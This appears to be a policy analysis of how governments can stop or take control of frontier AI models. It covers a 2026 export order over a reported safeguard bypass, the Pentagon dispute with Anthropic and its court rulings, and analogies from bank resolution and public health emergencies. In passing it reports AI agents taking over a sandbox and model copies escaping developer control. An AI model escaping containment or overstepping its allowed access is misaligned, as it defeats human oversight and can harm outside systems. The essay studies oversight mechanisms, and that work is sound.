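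The government could also argue that a foreigner with access to a model can extract much of its value through distillation, which means asking the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The reply in Harvard Law Review is based on how the regulations treat ordinary software. Giving a foreigner a finished program does not count as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from the program to its source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model different.

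The main argument against the order is that remote use of software has not traditionally counted as an export. BIS took that position in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website when the order went out, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably not have been necessary if the Commerce Department already had that power.

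The order's breadth is another weakness. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the rule Lutnick cited concerns specific countries, and he applied it to citizens of every country. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

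The critics seem to have the better argument about ordinary customers, though Rozenshtein considered the order at least plausible on its face. The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so the courts may never settle the question. Anthropic could not wait for an answer because it faced criminal penalties from the moment the letter arrived. It complied while saying publicly that it disagreed.

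### Two accounts of the danger

The administration said it had acted reluctantly. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Lawrence reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) that a senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness".

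In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler answered questions about the order at a House hearing (S&P Global, 2026). Members asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler replied, "It wasn't based on a phone call," and said the department had evaluated the risks of letting the model spread. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

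Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood a minor finding. On the day of the order, it said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a bypass, and that the bypass amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company reviewed a demonstration and found a few simple vulnerabilities that were already known. Before launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

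Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same attack code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

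The public evidence on the severity of the bypass favours Anthropic, because it named the models it had tested and others could repeat the comparison. The government offered nothing as specific. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. Some reporting suggested that officials also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, although *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that this came from a single source and that Anthropic said nobody had raised it.

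Sacks's claim that Anthropic refused a request to act is harder to assess, because the company's statement of 12 June does not mention a request. If Sacks is right, the government made a request before it issued an order, and the two sides could not agree because they had no shared measure of how serious a bypass had to be to justify action.

### The five questions applied to the June order

1. The trigger was an official's judgement, with no published threshold. Hoefer distinguishes two tests that the government might have had in mind. It could ask whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools, or simply whether the model has a dangerous ability. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, Fable 5 would have passed the first test. It might well have failed the second, as would most frontier models. Hoefer sees a serious case for the second test even so, because nobody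 can take back an ability once it has spread, and it is easier for an agency to apply. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it.

2. The Commerce Secretary decided. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler said that "is informed" letters do not need their approval. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

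3. Anthropic formally lost the right to serve foreign nationals, and in practice lost all external deployment of both models. It obeyed the order but kept the weights and remained free to train. The order affected internal deployment too, because it barred foreign staff from the models. Rozenshtein warned that a control of this kind could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

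4. Nobody could have checked compliance by nationality. Export inspectors normally track serial numbers and visit sites, as the R Street Institute explains, and a hosted model offers them neither. An American could also have passed the model's answers to a foreigner without breaking the terms of the order. The total shutdown was much easier to check, since any customer could see that the models were gone. It still did not reveal whether Anthropic's foreign employees were using them internally.

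5. Control returned through negotiation. Officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, but they published no test for this. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* found it unclear what had changed, especially on access by foreigners. The answer may be that nothing had. Foreign nationals got Fable 5 back along with everyone else, which suggests that the government's real concern was the safeguards and that nationality was only the part of the problem export law could reach.

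Because officials used export law, the order was both too broad and badly aimed. They were worried about one bypass and could have asked for a temporary block on cybersecurity requests or a pause while Anthropic retrained its classifier. Export law let them act that evening, but only by restricting who could use the models.

### The Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024 under terms that had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. He offered to help the Pentagon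 move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other federal agencies. He also raised the option of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. That law is for securing supplies essential to national defence, so using it would have treated Anthropic as indispensable even though he was also threatening to label it a danger to national security.

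Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation, which his under secretary, Emil Michael, had justified in a memorandum. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

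The Pentagon originally claimed that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a military operation but later dropped that claim, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Once Anthropic supplies a model for Pentagon systems, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A developer that promises to switch off a model as part of a handover may therefore be unable to switch off copies it has supplied to others.

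### The court rulings

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One law, Section 3252 of Title 10, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems if an adversary might sabotage or subvert them. Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the company did not fit the law's definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising official policy, and had denied it due process by acting before it could respond.

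The Pentagon had also skipped several of the law's safeguards. Its own regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The law also required the Pentagon to decide that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but Lin found nothing in the record about which ones it had considered.

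The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the government. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also found no constitutional violation, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records.

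The two courts can disagree about the designation partly because they applied different laws, but they also viewed the technology differently. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box" at the appeal hearing, meaning that nobody can fully explain how it reaches its answers. Lin accepted that, but pointed out that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If unpredictability is enough to justify exclusion, officials could exclude any AI company they chose.

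On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

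### Whether a government would abuse the power

A government that can stop a model in an emergency can also stop it, or threaten to, for other reasons. The R Street Institute argues that the June order created a tool any administration could use against a company it found inconvenient, without having to show actual harm. Developers have reason to consider this risk before they promise to obey an outside authority.

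The evidence that the June order itself was retaliation is circumstantial. It came while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, and the government did not restrict GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order and linked it to his decision to expel the company. On the other hand, a department other than the Pentagon issued the order, after an outside report of a bypass. Two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 as well, so they were not concerned with Anthropic alone. None of the commitments that Anthropic announced at the end dealt with military use.

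Kessler gave more direct evidence of a second purpose. When a congressman asked how BIS could make the next developer come forward for the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409, Kessler said companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow that process. Early review may be a good idea, but Kessler was describing the power to stop a model as a general means of securing cooperation rather than an emergency measure.

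The Pentagon dispute is the clearest warning of how an authority could misuse control over a developer's releases. Hegseth threatened to cut Anthropic off unless it weakened its safeguards by removing restrictions on its model. An authority that controlled releases could similarly hold back an unrelated product until the company agreed to let the government use its models for surveillance.

The usual reply is that written triggers and independent review make such abuse less likely, and the Pentagon case partly supports this. Congress had defined a supply chain risk and required specific steps. Hegseth went ahead anyway, but the statute gave Lin a standard for judging the designation. It also seems to have narrowed what the government was willing to defend. Hegseth had banned military contractors from all business with Anthropic, yet *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War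 Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the Justice Department told Lin's court they could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. No comparable standard applied to the June order, so Anthropic could argue that the order was unreasonable but not that the facts failed to meet a test.

The appeals court's ruling makes this less reassuring for developers. The 2018 law also contains a definition and procedures, including notice and a chance to respond, which Anthropic says Hegseth skipped, but the majority upheld the designation. In April the same court had refused to suspend it while the case continued, weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during an active conflict. Judges are likely to defer in the same way in an AI emergency, when officials will also say that lives are at stake and that there is no time to explain.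 They have little reason not to defer if the trigger depends on an official's view of "risk", but if it depends on an observable event, they can at least check whether the event happened.

Review also has to be fast. Anthropic sued in California on 9 March and had a temporary injunction before the end of the month. That is quick for a court, but the whole June restriction lasted about as long, so at that pace Anthropic would have settled before a judge could rule on the June order. A developer would be better protected if such an order expired after a few days unless an independent reviewer renewed it.

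The Pentagon case also suggests that the evidence should come from a body with no contract or policy dispute with the developer. Such a body would have been more credible than Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic when he assessed the risk it posed. In an essay days before the June order, Amodei had similarly supported giving the government power to block a model that third-party assessment found unacceptably risky, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

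A developer can limit only the new authority it grants, so even a carefully limited commitment would not stop a government from using the powers it already has. If Anthropic had signed such a commitment in May, Lutnick could still have sent his letter in June. Officials might have been less tempted to send it, because they would have had a quicker and better-targeted way to deal with the bypass. The letter might also have been harder to justify if they had ignored the commitment.

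## How failing banks are handed to a public authority

Officials who take over a failing bank use resolution, a procedure legislators designed for that purpose, whereas the Commerce Secretary had to adapt export law, which was written for other purposes, to stop Anthropic's models in June 2026. In resolution, a public authority takes control of the bank and sells it, restructures it or winds it down. In the United States, the authority is usually the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the federal agency that insures customers' deposits. If all goes well, the FDIC takes control on a Friday and the branches open on Monday under a new owner.

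Bank resolution is the most developed system for quickly taking control of a private firm, but its record is mixed. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed before the legal thresholds for intervention had any effect. A week later, the Swiss authorities set aside the plan they had prepared for Credit Suisse.

### Capital thresholds that force regulators to act

A bank's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes. This is the owners' money, and it absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. Under a 1991 law, codified under the heading "Prompt corrective action", regulators sort banks into five categories by capital and must take stronger measures as a bank falls into lower ones. The figures below come from *Capital measures and capital category definitions* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, and apply to banks that the Federal Reserve supervises. Unlike the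 leverage ratio, the first ratio counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones.

| Category | Total capital against risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | Ordinary supervision |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Ordinary supervision |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days |
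| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | The regulator must impose at least one stronger measure, such as a forced sale of shares or the dismissal of directors |
| Critically undercapitalised | A separate test: tangible equity is 2% of total assets or less | | The regulator must appoint a receiver within 90 days or justify an alternative |

A bank becomes undercapitalised if it misses any of the required ratios, including two that aren't in the table. It then can't pay dividends, and it generally can't grow until the regulator accepts its plan to restore capital. The regulator has about 60 days to decide and may accept the plan only if its assumptions are realistic. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to 5% of the bank's assets.

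For a bank in the lowest category, the regulator must appoint a receiver unless it documents why another action would work better and the FDIC agrees. A decision to take another action lapses after 90 days unless the regulator makes a new one. If, after 270 days, the bank's capital remains critically low on average over the next calendar quarter, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The only exception is if the regulator finds that the bank meets several conditions, such as having positive net worth, and the heads of both agencies certify that the bank is viable.

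These deadlines restrain the regulator as much as the bank. A supervisor who has overseen a bank for years may prefer to give it one more quarter, because closing it would look like admitting failure. Congress passed the law after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when regulators let insolvent lenders stay open and the losses grew. If a failure now costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, an inspector general must investigate how the regulator supervised the bank. An authority that oversees AI developers would also be tempted to wait, particularly if its government relied on their models.

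If regulators find a bank in an unsafe condition, they can treat it as though it were one category lower, after giving it notice and a chance to be heard. They can't use this power to move a bank into the critical category.

### What the receiver takes over

Officials can take over a bank for reasons other than low capital. The U.S. Code lists thirteen grounds for appointing a receiver. Officials can appoint one if the bank will probably be unable to meet withdrawals, if it hides its books or refuses to let examiners inspect them, or if its own board consents.

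The regulator that licensed a failing bank usually closes it and appoints the FDIC as receiver. That regulator is a state official for a state bank and the Comptroller of the Currency for a national bank. So one body normally decides that the bank has failed and another takes control of it, although the FDIC can appoint itself when it needs to protect the insurance fund.

The FDIC then takes over "all rights, titles, powers, and privileges" of the bank, including those of its shareholders, directors and officers. It can run the bank, merge it with another or transfer its assets without anyone's consent. It can also move the business into a bridge bank, a temporary institution that it controls while it looks for a buyer. No other agency can direct how it uses these powers as receiver.

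A receiver usually ends the bank's existence. The law also allows for a conservator, who tries to restore the bank's soundness and keep it operating. Conservatorship is the closer parallel for AI, because a developer would presumably expect its model back after an emergency. However, banking authorities mostly use receivership.

The bank can challenge some of these appointments in court within 30 days, and a judge who agrees with it can order the FDIC's removal, but the FDIC is in charge in the meantime. Directors who consent to an appointment in good faith are not liable to shareholders or creditors for doing so.

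### Title II and the 24-hour court ruling

This procedure covers insured banks, but the largest banks belong to groups with a parent company and many other businesses. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created a separate procedure for such companies in Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act. According to the U.S. Code, it works as follows:

1. The boards of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC each vote on whether to recommend a takeover. Both need a two-thirds majority. For a securities broker the Securities and Exchange Commission votes in place of the FDIC, and for an insurer the director of the Federal Insurance Office must approve.
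2. The Treasury Secretary consults the president and decides whether the company meets seven conditions. Among them, it must be in default or in danger of default, its failure under ordinary law must threaten financial stability, and no private rescue can be available.
3. If the company's board consents, the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver.
4. If the board refuses, the Secretary files a sealed petition with the federal district court in Washington. The company can oppose it at a confidential hearing.
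5. The court has 24 hours. If it has not ruled by then, the petition succeeds automatically.
6. The company has 30 days to appeal, but no court can suspend the takeover while the appeal continues.

The FDIC's appointment ends after three years, although limited extensions are possible. Another section of the U.S. Code also lets the FDIC take over failing subsidiaries if the Secretary agrees.

The company gets a hearing, at which the judge considers only whether the Secretary had a reasonable basis for finding that it is a financial company and is failing or close to it. The judge doesn't review whether its failure would endanger the financial system, which is the most speculative part of the case. Anyone who recklessly reveals the petition risks five years in prison, because news of it could start the panic that the takeover is meant to prevent.

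Even so, a company facing Title II has protections that Anthropic lacked in June. Several bodies must agree before Title II is used, whereas an "is informed" letter needs no approval from other departments. Anthropic could have sued, but nothing obliged a court to rule within a day. Title II's rule that a court's silence counts as approval is easier to defend for a short pause in running a model than for breaking up a company, because the developer can switch the model back on if a court later finds a mistake.

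Under the U.S. Code, directors who consent in good faith to give up control are protected from claims by shareholders and creditors for doing so, but the FDIC must still remove any directors and managers responsible for the company's failure. Directors of an AI company might well want similar protection before agreeing to a handover, depending on their duties under company law.

Title II remains untested. *Financial Company Bankruptcies* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDIC was still writing some of the procedures for using it fifteen years after Congress granted the power. The FDIC's inspector general had made 17 recommendations in 2023. By March 2025 the agency had fully addressed seven, and it warned that planned staff cuts might delay the rest.

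### Living wills

Title II is a fallback, and the Dodd-Frank Act also requires large financial companies to plan for their own failure under ordinary bankruptcy law. These resolution plans, or living wills, are confidential except for a summary that regulators publish, according to the Federal Reserve (2025).

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review each plan and grade each weakness as a deficiency or a shortcoming. A deficiency could make the plan unworkable, and the company generally has 90 days to fix it. A shortcoming only raises doubts about whether the plan would work, and the company can fix it in the next plan. If the two agencies disagree about the grade, the milder one applies. Reviewers rely mostly on professional judgement, but they also test particular abilities, such as whether a company can calculate how much cash it needs to keep its subsidiaries running before and after the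 parent files for bankruptcy.

Between 2013 and 2023 the agencies found 20 deficiencies, 18 of them in five plans that large US banks submitted in 2015. They also found 151 shortcomings in the plans of the world's most important banks. GAO found that 86% of all weaknesses were in plans from the first three years, and that companies generally fixed them on time. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for certain domestic and foreign banking* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the agencies found no deficiencies or shortcomings in the plans of the eight largest US banks and 56 foreign ones. That September they had doubts about whether American Express's plan would work, but issued no formal deficiency to it or to the 14 other banks they reviewed, according to Sanneh's *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will* (2026).

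The regulators attribute the decline to better plans and a better understanding of the problems. That may be right, but nobody has yet carried out a plan for any of the biggest banks, so a clean review is weak evidence that a plan would work.

Some of the officials in charge share these doubts. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency and a member of the FDIC's board, abstained from the May vote, citing "fundamental issues" with the planning process (Gould (2026)). His agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, later called planning a "compliance exercise" and urged the FDIC to rebuild its ability to carry out resolutions instead (OCC (2026)). The FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, said in May that the agency was reconsidering several of its rules (*Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters*).

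In June the FDIC proposed removing more than half of the required content from the separate plans that insured banks file. The FDIC would concentrate on operational information it could use when a bank fails, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026). Hill also proposed lower insurance fees for large banks that can show they would give the FDIC fast access to their data and systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDIC’s Hill Plans Cuts to Bank Deposit Insurance Fund Fees* (2026).

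In Hill's example, a bank that can produce an accurate list of key employees on the day it fails helps the FDIC more than a list already included in a plan. A plan for stopping an AI model has the same weakness if it depends on an old inventory. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI did not find and shut down the last version of the model family involved until 29 July. A rehearsed search might have found it sooner.

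### The resolution stay protocol

Even with a good plan, a bank's trading partners can make its failure worse. Big banks hold huge numbers of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. These often let one side end the contract if the other side, or its parent company, fails. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, most of its trading partners ended their contracts, which added to the losses and confusion.

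Under US law, counterparties can't terminate contracts because of the takeover until 5 p.m. on the business day after the FDIC becomes receiver. The FDIC can use that time to transfer the contracts to a sound company. But many contracts are under English or other foreign law, and a foreign court might not enforce this US rule.

The banks dealt with this gap by contract. In late 2014 eighteen large banks signed a protocol written by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the industry's trade body. Each agreed to respect the legal stays of the others' home countries, even in contracts under foreign law. They also gave up some of their legal rights to terminate contracts when a counterparty's parent enters US bankruptcy. Signing the protocol amends a bank's contracts with every other signatory at once, so nobody has to renegotiate thousands of agreements.

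The protocol is probably the closest example in banking of an advance commitment to cooperate with an outside authority. Each bank gave up a right that would be most valuable to it in a crisis, but the others were making the same promise, so no signatory was put at a disadvantage. A court can enforce the promise because it is part of the contract. Regulators had pressed for the protocol from the start, and in 2017 US agencies made similar terms compulsory for the largest banks, which brought in many counterparties that had not signed.

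AI developers depend on contracts too. A customer might claim damages if the model it uses goes offline, and a cloud company might treat a government takeover as grounds for ending its service. The developer could ask both to agree in advance that a handover does not count as a breach. This would remove a financial reason to resist an order and keep the cloud computers available if the authority wanted engineers to examine the model.

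### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank had invested heavily in bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. On Wednesday 8 March it announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. On Thursday customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. The bank ended the day with a negative cash balance of about $958 million, according to the closure order from California's bank regulator. Customers had about $100 billion more in withdrawals waiting for Friday, when the regulator closed the bank in the morning and appointed the FDIC as receiver, less than two days after the announcement.

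The capital thresholds played no part, because the bank's reported ratios still put it in the top category. Accounting rules let it value bonds it intended to hold until maturity at roughly what it had paid for them, so about $15 billion of losses did not reduce its reported capital. Even accurate figures might not have helped that week, because the bank lost its cash in a day and the law gives an undercapitalised bank 45 days to write a plan.

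The regulator could act because low capital was not the only trigger for closing a bank. It closed this one for insolvency and lack of liquidity, the second meaning that the bank could no longer pay customers the money they were asking for. A threshold can force a reluctant official to act on a slow problem, but a fast problem needs a trigger tied to an event and an official with authority to recognise that event within hours.

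On Sunday 12 March the Treasury Secretary approved an exception that let the FDIC protect all depositors, including those above the insurance limit. The FDIC ran the business through a bridge bank and sold most of it to First Citizens Bank on 26 March. Even after the takeover, deposits kept leaving and the business lost value before the sale, according to Hill (2025) in *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*.

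Signature Bank and First Republic Bank also failed that spring. The three receiverships took on $273 billion of borrowing from the Federal Reserve, and the FDIC needed almost nine months to repay it. The penalty interest alone cost the insurance fund about $1 billion. Hill concluded that running a failed bank is usually a poor outcome and that the FDIC should try to sell it over the weekend. The agency also replaced its software for comparing bids, which took days, with a version that takes hours. The FDIC had decades of practice, full legal powers and a large fund, yet it found operating an unfamiliar institution expensive and difficult.

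### Credit Suisse, March 2023

The Swiss authorities had more warning. Customers had been leaving Credit Suisse for months. On Thursday 16 March the bank said it would borrow up to 50 billion Swiss francs from the central bank, but this did not restore confidence.

The authorities had a resolution plan ready. It relied on a bail-in, which converts a failing bank's bonds into shares so that its lenders, rather than taxpayers, provide new capital. The bank would have stayed open with new owners and tens of billions of francs in additional capital.

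On Sunday 19 March the government announced instead that UBS, the country's other big bank, would buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs. It used emergency powers to let the merger go ahead without a shareholder vote. The central bank offered up to 200 billion francs in loans, and the government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses. The financial regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write off about 16 billion francs of a special class of bonds. Shareholders still received something, although they would normally lose everything before bondholders lost anything.

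Swiss officials feared that a bail-in of such a large bank, which nobody had tried before, would spread the panic. There was also a legal obstacle that years of planning had not resolved. Some of the bonds belonged to American investors, and Hill recounts that staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission said a bail-in would have faced challenges under US securities law. Hill argued that if it is uncertain whether such bonds can absorb losses, the whole strategy for resolving a bank this way comes into question.

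The plan still had some value because it gave the authorities an alternative if UBS withdrew. They may have been right not to use it, since they had a willing buyer. But bondholders had bought under published terms, and many felt that the government had changed the rules over a weekend. In October 2025, two and a half years into the dispute, a Swiss court held that the write-off had been unlawful, and FINMA said it would appeal.

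A developer should therefore not assume that the authority will follow the agreed procedure, especially if the procedure is untested and an easier option is available. The US capital rules partly address this problem. An official who wants to depart from the prescribed step must write down the reasons and get a second agency's agreement, and the permission expires. The same conditions could apply to an authority that wanted to go beyond an agreed response to an AI emergency.

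### Where the comparison with AI fails

The largest gap is in measurement. Federal law requires accounting standards that "accurately reflect the capital" of banks, and banks report their figures to supervisors who can inspect the books. The resulting capital ratio can mislead, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank, but everyone agrees on how to calculate it. There is no equivalent number for how dangerous an AI model is. After months of testing, Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed a threshold for biological weapons. Copying the 2% rule with an invented danger score would give officials a precise figure based on little evidence.

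The sequence of deadlines is more useful than the figures. Regulators could attach similar duties to facts that are easier to establish, such as a model escaping its test environment or a developer refusing to let inspectors in. Such a refusal already has a counterpart in banking, where concealing records is a ground for receivership.

Staffing an AI authority would also be difficult. A receiver can run a bank because banks resemble one another and most of the employees stay. Even when a very large bank fails, the FDIC expects to replace the most senior leaders but keep key staff. It also trains people from across the agency to help with such failures. An AI authority would have few people who had operated a frontier model, and it would rarely get to practise. It could also lose the developer's engineers, who can easily find work at a rival.

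The FDIC's preferred solution, a quick sale, would not help much either. The firms most able to run a frontier model are its developer's competitors. Giving them the weights in an emergency would create another copy of a dangerous model and reward a rival. In most cases the authority would do better to give orders and supervise the developer's engineers as they carry them out. If hospitals or other essential users depended on the model, the authority might let a restricted service continue for them, much as a bridge bank keeps payments going.

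Control of the assets also works differently. A bank's loans are legal claims, so once the FDIC has title to them, borrowers owe their payments to the FDIC, even if a former manager kept a copy of the files. A court order can transfer ownership of a model's weights, but the transfer does not disable any copies or stop a model that has escaped its developer's control. Receivership would therefore work better when a developer is reckless or collapsing than when it has already lost control of its model. To handle a loss of control, the authority needs to know beforehand where every copy is.

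In return for accepting terms that include resolution, banks get deposit insurance, which attracts customers, and loans from the Federal Reserve when they run short of cash. AI developers have no comparable benefit to lose, so a government that wants them to accept similar terms may have to offer one. Protecting directors from lawsuits and having customers agree not to claim damages would cost the government little. It could also offer faster reviews to developers that have rehearsed a shutdown, much as Hill proposed lower insurance fees for well-prepared banks.

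## How public health emergencies are declared and limited

Health officials often have to declare an emergency before they know how dangerous a disease is. They have no single measure like a bank's capital ratio to guide them, so the law relies on their judgement and tries to limit what they can do. An authority overseeing AI developers would be in much the same position.

In the United States, the health secretary can declare a public health emergency, which mainly releases money and relaxes rules. The World Health Organization (WHO) has governments answer four questions about an outbreak, and its Director-General then decides whether to declare an international emergency. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a company to recall food, but only after asking it to do so voluntarily. COVID-19 strained the first two systems. WHO probably declared its emergency too late, most governments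 did little for a month afterwards, and some emergency measures then lasted for years.

### The US declaration under section 319

Section 319 of the Public Health Service Act lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services declare an emergency because of a disease, an outbreak or a bioterrorist attack. The Secretary should consult public health officials as necessary and must notify Congress within 48 hours, according to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Declaration*, a guide from the health department's preparedness office. Congress does not have to approve the declaration. The statute does not define a public health emergency, so in practice the Secretary decides whether one exists.

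Because the standard is so loose, the powers that a declaration gives the Secretary matter a lot. The Secretary can award grants and contracts, draw on emergency funds, hire temporary staff without the usual competition and extend reporting deadlines. Some powers also depend on a second official. The Secretary can waive certain Medicare and Medicaid rules, for instance, only if the president has also declared an emergency or disaster. The powers on ASPR's list don't include closing businesses or confining people.

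The declaration can also be a necessary step towards using powers in other laws, as ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Declaration Q&As* explains. American Action Forum's *Primer* gives the example of permitting the emergency use of medical products. Most declarations are much more routine and cover a single state after severe weather.

A declaration lapses after 90 days, or earlier if the Secretary declares the emergency over. The U.S. Code allows the Secretary to renew it "on the basis of the same or additional facts". The same person declares, renews and ends the emergency, and needs no new evidence to continue it. Banking law is stricter, since a regulator needs the FDIC's agreement to delay a receivership.

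### Four questions about an outbreak

The International Health Regulations are binding rules on outbreaks that might cross borders, and almost every country has accepted some version of them. The current text dates from 2005, with amendments in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024). Governments must be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. They do so with a set of questions in Annex 2:

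1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. It must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from the wild virus or a new subtype of human influenza, regardless of the answers.

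Examples in the annex guide the answers. Infections among health workers suggest a serious event, and an unknown cause makes an event unusual. An event can count as serious even when few people, or none, have fallen ill. This low threshold is tolerable because a notification imposes no restrictions and only leads WHO to start looking at the evidence.

WHO can follow up reports from other sources without waiting for a notification, and the government concerned must give a first reply within 24 hours. If that government turns down WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other countries.

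An AI developer could answer similar questions after an incident, considering spread beyond its own systems instead of spread across borders. The sandbox takeover that OpenAI discovered on 5 July 2026 was unusual, and the agents arguably posed a significant risk of reaching outside systems. If such a rule had existed, two positive answers that day would have required OpenAI to notify an authority by 6 July, five days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. The weakness is that the developer would still be assessing itself.

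### The Director-General and the emergency committee

After a notification, WHO's Director-General consults the affected government and then decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern". If the two cannot agree within 48 hours, the process continues anyway.

The Director-General also seeks advice from an emergency committee of outside experts, whom the Director-General selects. At least one should be nominated by the affected country. That country can put its case to the committee but cannot postpone the meeting, and the Director-General makes the final decision. A developer could reasonably ask for the same treatment in an AI emergency, with a right to speak and to nominate an expert but no power to delay.

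The committee's influence has varied. In January 2020 its members were divided over COVID-19, and the Director-General waited to declare an emergency. In July 2022 most members opposed declaring one over mpox, but he did so anyway.

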